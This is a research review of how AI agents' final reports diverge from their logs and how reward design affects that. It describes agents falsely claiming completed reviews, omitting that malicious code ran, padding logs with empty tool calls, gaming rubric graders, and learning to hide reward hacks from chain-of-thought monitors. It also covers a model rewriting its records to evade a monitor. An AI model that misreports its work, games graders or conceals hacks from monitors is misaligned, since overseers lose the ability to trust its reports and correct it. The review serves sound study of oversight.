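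Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans agents had stated earlier. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. That would be the same fault as in the ward notes on Najib Naagi, which followed the schedule for checks rather than the checks themselves. However, part of the pattern results from how they calculated it. A report can match the plan better than it matches the log only if the agent departed from the plan, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan.

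An omission from a report matters when the missing fact would change what the reader does next. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects that contained a trap file with the same name as a software module. A program that tries to load the module loads this file instead and runs its hidden code. The hidden code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of them (74%), the agent expressed awareness of a risk in its trace, but only 13 of the 62 final reports (21%) mentioned the security issue. Some of those 13 falsely denied that the code had run.

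In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of documents or code. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

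The false claims hid defects that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed long, demanding reviews after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

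### What a reader of the report alone could catch

Most of these gaps fit one of four types. None of the studies tested people who had only the report, so the last column is inferred from what each error leaves visible.

| Type | Example | Could a reader catch it without the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: nothing in the log matches the claim | An agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) after only reading files and test results (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich) | Rarely, unless it contradicts something else in the report |
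| Omission: the agent leaves out something the reader needs | An agent reviewed part of a project and did not mention the unread files (Smyth and colleagues) | Sometimes, if the reader knows what the report should cover |
| Misattribution: a real result appears as the result of something else | An agent reported a multiplier of 1.57, which was really a time in seconds (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Rarely, unless the value is implausible |
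| Overstated check: the agent ran a check but claimed that it proved more | An agent reported "All clean" when the output it kept showed only that a tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes (Yang and colleagues) | Sometimes, if the agent quotes the output or describes the check |

Automatic graders that rely on a report's wording do badly. Gurram scored the same 306 runs by Gemini-2.0-Flash with two programs. One looked for words from a reference description and passed 63.4% of the answers, because they mentioned the right city or event. The other checked the tools called, the values sent to them and the results, and it passed 5.6%.

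Language models are not reliably better at this. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five of them to spot runs in which an agent had wrongly claimed success. On one benchmark, the best score was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it succeeded because some agents are always confident. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents that operate a computer through its screen. The stronger agent completed 80.3% of its tasks and never declared failure. Its claims of completion were correct 80.7% of the time, so they gave a user almost no information beyond its overall success rate. The weaker agent completed 31.3% of its tasks and declared failure 142 times. Only 44.9% of its claims of completion were correct, but they gave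 a user more information about which tasks had succeeded.

Access to the log helps graders a great deal if they know what to look for. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with everything in the log before the report. On 2,356 claims that they had labelled themselves, it found 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. When the same model had the same logs but was only asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct.

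At these rates, FaithDetector missed about 60 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims, while the simpler request missed nearly 200. The researchers who labelled the claims also designed the detector, so the labels and the detector may miss the same errors. In one false alarm, the detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had never looked for the file. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Any check of this kind also depends on the log being complete.

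### Why grading is only one possible cause

These studies measure a gap between reports and logs. None of them tested whether grading the agents differently changed their reports, so they can't show that grading caused the gap.

An agent may have lost track of what it did. In a long session, the harness may drop or condense the early steps, and the model then writes its report without them. This can't explain the unread files in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, because they made sure the files would fit within each model's context limit. Tang and colleagues blamed lost context for only 4.3% of the episodes they studied, but for about half of the misreported work, they couldn't determine the cause from the log.

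An agent can also make a true statement false by shortening it, as when "The plug-in started with a stand-in for the real program" becomes "the plug-in starts". Other false statements are probably simple mistakes, such as counting fourteen items on a list of ten. People make such mistakes too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half the papers.

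Tools can mislead an agent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed to return a value they needed, and found that whether the agent made up a value depended most on whether the tool signalled its failure. This suggests making error messages clearer, which would be worthwhile whatever effect grading has.

In clinical notes, the direction of the errors hinted at their cause, because work done for the record favours what the reader wants to see. The many overstated successes in agents' reports seem to fit that pattern, but the studies weren't designed to detect errors in the other direction. Yang and colleagues started from users' complaints, and few users complain that an agent did more than it reported. Smyth and colleagues had no category for an agent that read every file and said it hadn't. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labels don't separate misplaced numbers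 that made the paper look better from those that didn't.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training plays a part, because a grader who can't see the work may prefer a report of complete success to one that admits a gap. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. This explanation could hold even though nobody grades the sessions in SWE-chat, because an agent could keep a habit it learned in training. Testing it requires training experiments that change what the grader rewards and keep the tasks the same.

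## Rewarding the steps that appear in an agent's log

Researchers have run training experiments that vary what a grader rewards. Most measured pointless steps or the quality of answers, not whether agents' final reports were true. The results are relevant to deciding whether to reward an agent only for finished work or also for signs of work in its log.

### Why trainers reward steps at all

With an *outcome reward*, the score depends only on whether the agent completed the task. Suppose a coding agent takes sixty steps to repair a program, and the whole run scores 1 if the program passes hidden tests or −1 if it fails. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training makes every step of an above-average attempt more likely and every step of a below-average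 one less likely. If the agent listed the same folder twenty times before finding the bug in an above-average attempt, training makes the repeated listing more likely along with the repair.

Outcome rewards also give no guidance when every attempt gets the same score. If all 32 attempts at a hard task fail, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from them. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested a model on a benchmark task called regex-chess before training and at three points during it. The first three versions failed, so an outcome reward would give them the same score, but the share of stages they completed rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The last version solved the task.

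A *process reward* gives points for steps in the log, such as searching, testing or finishing a stage of a plan. It could have scored the second version of that model higher than the first, but it could also give a higher score to a model that had only learned to make its log look busier.

However, agents can take empty steps without any process reward, so repeated searches in a log are not enough to show that someone rewarded searching. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) describes search agents whose training reward depended on the correctness of their final answer. The agents improved at first, then began repeating the same tool calls while their reward declined. Singh and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the falling reward suggests that training had become unstable, not that repetition was increasing the reward.

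### A bonus for every tool call

Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model could send code to an interpreter, which ran it and returned the result. Its early code often failed because it used undefined variables, or returned nothing because it didn't print the answer. Without a reward for using the interpreter, the model soon stopped using code and reasoned in text instead.

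They therefore added a bonus for tool calls:

reward = outcome + μ · min(1, 0.1 · n) + format

The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and n is the number of turns with a valid tool call. The format term adds 0.1 if the model puts every action between the right tags. The weight μ starts at 1 and falls smoothly to 0, which takes 200 rounds of training in the paper's example schedule.

Because the terms are added together, a failed run gets the bonus too. At full weight, a failed run with one call scores −1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.8. With thirty calls, it scores −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1. Qin and colleagues capped the bonus to discourage meaningless repetition, and the cap ensures that any successful run outscores any failed one. But a failed run with ten calls still outscores a failed run with one.

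Suppose a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, making one call in seven of them and thirty in the other. The average score is about −0.69, and the thirty-call attempt scores 0.79 above that. Training will make the behaviour in that attempt more likely, even though it also failed. Once μ reaches 0, all eight attempts score −0.9 and this incentive disappears.

When Qin and colleagues did not phase out the bonus, the model learned to use the interpreter but then made so many calls that it reached its length limit before it could submit an answer, and its accuracy dropped. This is close to the multitask model's prediction that rewarding the record can increase the work if the reward is small but crowd it out if the reward is large.

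The fading bonus helped in some settings and hurt in others. Qin and colleagues added it to a method that trains the model again on its own past successes. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.1%. On simulated household tasks, the bonus raised the success rate of a small model from 77.3% to 88.9% but lowered that of a larger one from 90.6% to 85.2%. One possible reason is that the larger model already did well without encouragement to act more.

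A habit may also persist after the bonus that encouraged it ends. On questions that required searching an encyclopaedia, Qin and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model made about 14 calls per question and scored an average of 49.3%, against 49.1% for an earlier system. They attributed the number of calls to the exploration they had encouraged at the start of training.

### A bonus that depends on the answer

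Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained an agent to answer questions using a search engine that can miss the evidence if a query contains the wrong form of a name. Such an agent has to keep rewording its queries. They wanted to reward persistence, but worried that an unconditional bonus would encourage redundant searches, so they multiplied it by the score for the answer:

reward = accuracy + accuracy · min(0.15, 0.005 · n) − penalties

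A language model marks the answer at one of five levels from 0 to 1, and accuracy is 0.9 times that mark. If the answer gets a mark of 0, the searches add no reward. The table compares this reward with the additive bonus at full weight, before any penalties or limits on the total, for runs with the correct format.

| Run | Tool calls | Qin and colleagues | Nong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
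| Failed | 30 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fully correct | 1 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| Fully correct | 30 | 2.1 | 1.04 |

A failed run no longer earns a bonus for making thirty calls, but a correct run still does. A run with a mark of only 0.25 also earns a bonus, though a proportionally smaller one.

The training algorithm can enlarge the small difference between 0.90 and 1.04, because it divides each attempt's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose all sixteen attempts at an easy question are correct, half with one search and half with thirty. The long attempts end up one unit above average and the short ones one unit below. Right and wrong answers would be the same distance apart if half the attempts were right, half were wrong, and all used the same number of searches. On easy questions, the small bonus can therefore be the only thing training responds to, and it favours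 looking up the same fact thirty times over looking it up once.

The system deducts 0.05 for each repetition it detects, up to a total of 0.5. Another search adds at most 0.0045, so crude padding lowers the reward, but thirty pointless searches with different wording could still raise it. The trained agent shows no obvious sign of having learned to do this. It wrote an average of 6,124 tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with 9,947 for the model it started from. Its accuracy on the XBench benchmark rose from 51.1% to 59.8%, but the bonus alone can't be credited with that gain, because Nong and colleagues also gave the agent more room for text and removed old search results from its view.

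### Points for finishing a stage

Counting calls doesn't measure what they achieved. Wang, Friedland and colleagues tried to reward progress more directly. Their agent first explores the project and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a fault, repairing it and verifying the repair. A large language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and specifies what must be true at the end of each stage. After the run, a language model assigns the agent's steps to stages. Ordinary code checks the conditions it can, and a language model judges the rest from the log.

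Each step then receives a score:

step reward = outcome + k · stage

Outcome and stage are each 1 or −1, and k is 0.5 in a successful run and 0.2 in a failed one. A step in a successful run therefore scores 1.5 if its stage met the conditions and 0.5 if it did not. In a failed run, the scores are −0.8 and −1.2, so credit for stages never lifts a step in a failed run above one in a successful run.

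A second limit is that Wang, Friedland and colleagues use the stage term only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, because outcome rewards give the least stable guidance in those cases. Otherwise, every step gets only the outcome score. When every attempt has failed, the stage scores are the only difference between attempts, so no difference in outcome can offset a mistaken judgement about a stage.

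Lean makes the conditions precise, but it can't guarantee that a language model translated the plan correctly or judged the log fairly. To measure these errors, Wang, Friedland and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 logs from training. Claude disagreed with 4.84% of the stage scores, most often because a stretch of log was too long for the judge to read in full, which is a problem because padding makes logs longer.

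### Empty commands with and without a penalty

Wang, Friedland and colleagues warned that agents could learn to satisfy the judge by performing the expected steps without doing useful work. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix a fault, an agent could rerun the same test command several times without changing anything, and would look persistent in the log.

They therefore added a penalty. Ordinary code checks for a third identical command in a row, commands that only wait or exit, commands or scripts that only print fixed text, turns before the final one that contain no action, and commands repeated within a stage when nothing has changed. A step that matches any of these descriptions scores −1, or keeps its existing score if that is lower. Avoiding these steps earns nothing, so an agent can't collect points by taking many harmless ones. The penalty applies only in the groups that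 use stage scores.

The ritual occurred in training when Wang, Friedland and colleagues repeated a 30-round run of their smaller model without the penalty. The model then issued 66.8% more repeated commands than it had before training, while the version trained with the penalty issued almost none. Without the penalty, the model also made 18.7% more tool calls in total than with it, and repaired 49.4% of the faults in SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 56.0%. The added commands printed fixed text, reread things or served as placeholders. The researchers don't report how many of the repeated commands were tests, so their example of rerunning a test remains hypothetical.

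The count of repeated commands can miss some repetition because it uses the same rules as the penalty. An agent that added a blank line to a file between two test runs might escape both. The difference in repairs is better evidence that the penalty helped, because the benchmark's tests determined which repairs worked. Even without the penalty, training raised the model's score above its original 44.0%. The reward therefore produced both ritual and real improvement, and some of the improvement must have come from the outcome term.

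With the full method and longer training, the smaller model rose from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-Bench-Verified and from 16.1% to 29.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A larger, already strong model gained less, rising from 83.0% to 84.2% on SWE-Bench-Verified and from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.1. These gains include the effects of ordinary outcome training. In a shorter comparison, a model trained on outcomes alone improved for 15 rounds but was back near its starting level by round 20, while the model with stage rewards kept improving through all 30. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that outcome training always collapses so early.

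### Call budgets and redundant searches

An agent can also earn credit for empty work when a trainer rewards it for completing a list of required steps. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on simulated services such as a bank and a calendar, using a list of the tool calls each task required. Part of the reward was the share of required calls that the agent made in the right order. An extra call can't reduce that share and might match a missing one, so agents have a reason to make calls they don't need.

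Their remedy was a budget of 1.5 times the number of required calls, so a task that needs four calls allows six. Beyond that, the penalty grows with the excess as a fraction of the budget, so three calls over a budget of six draw the same penalty as six calls over a budget of twelve. Removing this component lowered results by a total of about 9 points across three benchmarks.

Setting a budget like this requires knowing how many calls a good solution takes. Abdelaziz and colleagues knew because they had generated the tasks along with their solutions, but nobody knows in advance how many files an agent must open to find an unfamiliar bug. Singh and colleagues instead used a reward in which a language model labels each search as new or as redundant with an earlier one. This is closer to what a trainer cares about, but it brings back a grader that the agent might fool, for instance by rewording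 a useless query until it counts as new.

### Training against a rubric

Many trainers use a language model to grade another model's output against a rubric, then reward the criteria the grader marks as met. The most careful experiments on this practice used single written answers in medicine and science, not agents' logs. They are still relevant to logs because in both cases a language model checks for signs of quality in text that the trained model wrote.

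Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model four times, twice on medical questions and twice on scientific ones. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the grader. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76 to 83% of criteria, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The panel's judgments did not affect the reward.

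Every 25 rounds, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had started crediting and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models judged unmet. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They treated a partly met criterion as fully met, inferred statements that weren't in the answer, or accepted material that was only roughly on topic. A log grader with the criterion "ran the tests and fixed every failure" could make the first mistake by crediting an agent that only ran the tests.

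*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a grader's flaw can cause such behaviour, because the researchers planted the flaw themselves. They gave answers a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the feature, and the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a medical benchmark, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

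### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

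On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics were responsible. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the model met more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. This evidence is correlational, and they did not test the explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric. The explanation is plausible because listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead.

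Rubrics for agents' logs can easily have the same imbalance. Items such as "searched for earlier reports of the bug", "ran the tests" and "checked the result" reward an agent when the step appears in the log, but don't penalize it for ignoring what it found.

### Quality that peaks while the score climbs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed the same problem through longer training. Every 20 rounds, two models graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. One was the cheap grader that supplied the training reward, and the other was a stronger model that cost about twenty times as much. On medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around round 240 and then began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score had fallen about 22 points from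 its peak by round 600.

The stronger grader isn't a perfect measure of quality, but a grader that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout training, not scores that start to decline halfway through. The decline also fits a change in the answers. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer ran to the maximum length.

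As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues left out a random selection of criteria in each round. They scored all attempts at a question against the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then raises the score only in rounds that include that criterion, while a better answer tends to score well on whatever criteria remain.

For the largest model trained, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none in the medical test, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters in an answer.

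Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an even chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time, so the shortcut is usually still rewarded. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together gave better results. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate one attempt from another did worse than ordinary training, possibly because these are often the criteria that the model is learning to game.

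Randomly dropping items from a log rubric is easy to try, but it can't add a missing criterion. If every item rewards the presence of a step, any random half of the items will too.

### Which flaws training finds first

A trainer who finds ten flaws in a grader may not have time to fix them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict which flaw training will exploit first. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model already produces it by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. The prediction needs both numbers because training can reinforce only what the model tries and the grader rewards.

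Suppose a grader accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the model uses it in only one run out of 10,000. The trick earns an undeserved reward about nine times in 100,000 runs. The grader accepts a second trick only 20% of the time, but the model uses it in one run out of 50, so it earns about 400 undeserved rewards. An audit of the grader alone would rank the first trick as more serious.

In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model always began with the flaw that had the highest product. The flaw with the highest grader error rate came first in only six. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an empty answer that the grader accepts is often the only attempt in its group to score, so it scores far above the average. One limitation is that Lyu and colleagues first trained the model to produce empty answers more often, because they were otherwise too rare to become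 established. Another is that the study used math problems rather than agent tasks.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also found that models discovered a planted flaw sooner when the feature it rewarded tended to accompany good answers early in training. In one set of tasks, models began exploiting the flaw at about round 116 when it rewarded favoured words, which appeared slightly more often in successful answers, and at about round 478 when it rewarded self-praise, which appeared less often in those answers.

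Both results suggest that diligent-looking steps are a likely target. Coding agents already run tests and reread files in ordinary work, and those steps often accompany success. A grader that credits them regardless of their purpose would reward a habit that the agent doesn't have to discover.

### When step rewards help and when they buy ritual

Step rewards help trainers most on tasks where every attempt fails. Empty steps also have the greatest advantage on those tasks, because no successful attempt outscores them. Nong and colleagues made the bonus depend on the answer, which removes the incentive for empty searches in failed runs. But the model still learns nothing from searching well on a question it never answers correctly. To teach such a model, a trainer has to reward some failed runs, and then needs a way to tell useful steps from empty ones.

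Rewarding logged steps is easiest when the agent can't earn the points without advancing the task. "A test that failed at the start now passes" is a better criterion than "ran the tests", which the agent can satisfy with a single command. The trainer has to run that test from a copy the agent can't edit. Otherwise, the simplest way to pass is to delete the difficult part of the test. For searches, a trainer could reward finding a document that the correct answer depends on, though this requires knowing the document in advance.

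When nobody can define progress so exactly, a temporary bonus for activity still makes sense for an agent that avoids a tool it needs. Qin and colleagues' model would not have learned to use the interpreter without encouragement. The bonus is much harder to justify for an agent that already uses its tools well, since the agent has little to learn from it and can still be rewarded for overusing them.

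Penalties for known rituals are useful because ordinary code can apply them consistently and with little compute. But they can also penalise honest work, such as rerunning an unchanged test to find out whether a failure is intermittent, and they cover only the tricks developers have thought of. In the toy tasks described earlier, penalising the detectable versions of a hack left the undetectable ones in place.

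A trainer can look for calls that an agent still makes only to earn reward by tracking the number of calls per run alongside a measure of success that isn't used in the reward, such as hidden tests or a stronger grader. Harder tasks may need more calls, so an increase alone is not a concern. If calls keep rising while the independent measure stays flat or falls, the trainer should read a sample of the added calls and check whether the agent used what they returned.

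## Grading an agent's written reasoning

An agent has to send a search to earn points for searching. No similar requirement limits the text it writes before each action, called its chain of thought (CoT). "The date is now correct" takes no more effort to write than "I may have clicked the wrong date", and neither sentence changes the booking. The final report is just as easy to write, but it comes only once, at the end, while the reasoning accompanies every action and gives the grader an interpretation of it.

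In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did no worse, so its success did not depend on the exact wording.

The content of the reasoning is harder to leave out, because models do better on difficult problems when they can write out the intermediate steps. Anthropic argues that if a topic is missing from the text, the model probably isn't thinking it through at length. A model that left out the middle of a long calculation would get more answers wrong, but it would lose nothing by leaving out "this is a bit of a cheat" or adding "the site has confirmed the booking". Remarks like these are the easiest to change, and a grader looking for signs of success or cheating will pay most attention to them.

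Developers still have good reason to read an agent's reasoning, because it can reveal a plan to delete a failing test before the agent deletes it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google considers monitors that read reasoning one of its most effective ways of supervising its models. Grading the reasoning can spoil this evidence. Training favours false claims of progress if confident reasoning raises the score, and silence about shortcuts if admitting them lowers it.

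### The same actions with different reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how far reasoning alone can change a grader's verdict. The researchers took 800 finished runs in which agents had used websites for tasks such as shopping and booking hotels. A language model rewrote the agents' reasoning in each run, while the recorded screenshots and actions stayed the same. Nine models then judged whether each run had succeeded, once with the original reasoning and once with each rewritten version.

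Some rewrites changed only the tone, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. In others, the agent made false claims about its progress, blamed the website for problems that never occurred, or redefined the task as something easier.

In one run, the agent had to book a hot spring package from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run because the date was wrong. After the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the system had confirmed the correct date, the grader passed the run, although the click on 31 March was still in the log.

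False claims of progress had the largest effect. GPT-4o passed about 29% of the failed runs when it saw the original reasoning and about 56% when it saw the rewritten reasoning. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90%, is a relative increase. In absolute terms, this kind of rewrite typically raised the more susceptible graders' pass rates for failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. A confident tone without new claims added 5 to 10 points, and a careful tone had less effect.

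The researchers then told the graders not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the actions and screenshots. The table shows how much the false claims of progress raised each grader's pass rate for failed runs, in percentage points.

| Grader | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

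The warning helped every grader in the table, but it also made graders reject more successful runs. Across the models, strong warnings or removing the reasoning cut reversed verdicts by up to 30 to 40%, while the share of successful runs that graders recognised fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make a grader stricter rather than better at telling real progress from invented progress.

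Hiding honest reasoning altogether lowered the share of successful runs that o4-mini recognised by about 13 percentage points, probably because a bare list of clicks is hard to follow. Taking a majority vote over many judgements, or letting the grader reason for longer, reduced the effect of the rewrites but did not remove it.

Difficulty reading the screenshots explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, false claims of progress still added 17.5 points for GPT-4o. The graders often accepted the agent's claims even though the descriptions contradicted them.

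These graders are old by the standards of late 2026. The ones that reasoned better about images were harder to fool, so newer models may be harder still. The runs also came from websites that the agents couldn't tamper with, so the results may not apply to coding agents, which can alter the files a grader looks at.

No agent learned to mislead a grader in this experiment, since the rewriting took place afterwards. A smaller trial came closer to ordinary use. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks, one with instructions to report problems plainly and the other with instructions to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but two graders overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. Because that agent was following instructions, this trial doesn't show an agent learning to mislead a grader either.

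Anthropic ran a similar test with a much newer model, Mythos Preview, which it had rewrite records of reward hacking so that a monitor would be less likely to notice. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every tested hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor. A developer who did train against the monitor would give the model far more than 50 attempts, with a score after each one.

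### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Suppose a coding agent scores 1 if its program passes the tests and, to discourage cheating, loses 1 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. On a task too hard for the agent, an honest attempt fails and scores 0. An attempt that cheats and admits it also scores 0, because the penalty cancels the reward. Only an attempt that cheats without admitting it scores 1, so training makes the agent more likely to cheat and hide it.

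Google found signs of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

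| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by a relative 26% |
| Hacking-related wording | Fell by a relative 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

These figures shouldn't be added or subtracted, because they count different things. The 26% refers to features of the finished solutions, the 61% to words, and the last row to the share of hacks that the model mentioned. That share fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative fall of 28%, so the 61% does not mean that the model admitted to 61% fewer hacks. It may have used fewer of the telltale words even in runs where it still disclosed the hack.

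A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working very well. Reading the full reasoning would have been more informative, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that letting the grader see the reasoning caused the earlier drop in mentions. It doesn't show that this also caused the extra hacking, which can increase in ordinary training too. Google analysed a single small run after the fact, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models. The direction of the change is less surprising, because OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had reported in 2025 that optimising the reasoning directly could teach a model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

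### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Google now avoids training directly against its monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic also try to keep reasoning away from the code and models that compute rewards, but both have found that some of it reached them anyway.

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that graders had been able to read several recent models' reasoning during part of their training. This affected 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building an automated system to search for it. A grader that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it, so the pressure may have been much weaker than in Google's run.

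OpenAI concluded that letting graders see the model's reasoning probably had no substantial effect. It shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence. Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

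Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence makes a large, obvious effect unlikely, but could miss a change confined to rare statements. In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model writes in one of every thousand affected runs that it wants to gain power, and the grader marks it down only in those runs. The model might then stop writing such things but otherwise reason as before, and the general measure would stay the same.

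Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, since the model would have to work out how to do it. But developers would have lost an early sign that the model had dangerous aims. Redwood put the chance that the exposure suppressed such signs at around 3%. OpenAI staff thought Redwood's example unlikely but could not share their reasons, and Redwood says its overall judgement relies on some trust in OpenAI.

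Anthropic's exposure was larger. The company said in its April report that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, all in computer use, office work or a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

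Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has newer estimates of the share of training episodes affected. They range from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, with 2.7% for that model's successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than in April because the two reports count episodes differently. Anthropic adds that it found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

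According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic now believes the exposure substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed. Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in general. If that summary is right, OpenAI's reassuring result doesn't hold for every accident of this kind. The two companies' results are hard to compare, though, because more of Mythos Preview's training was exposed, and a more capable model might keep secrets better regardless of exposure.

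Anthropic could probably have noticed the largest error with little work. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 randomly chosen episodes. The error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in 8% of episodes, so this check would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. But an earlier error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

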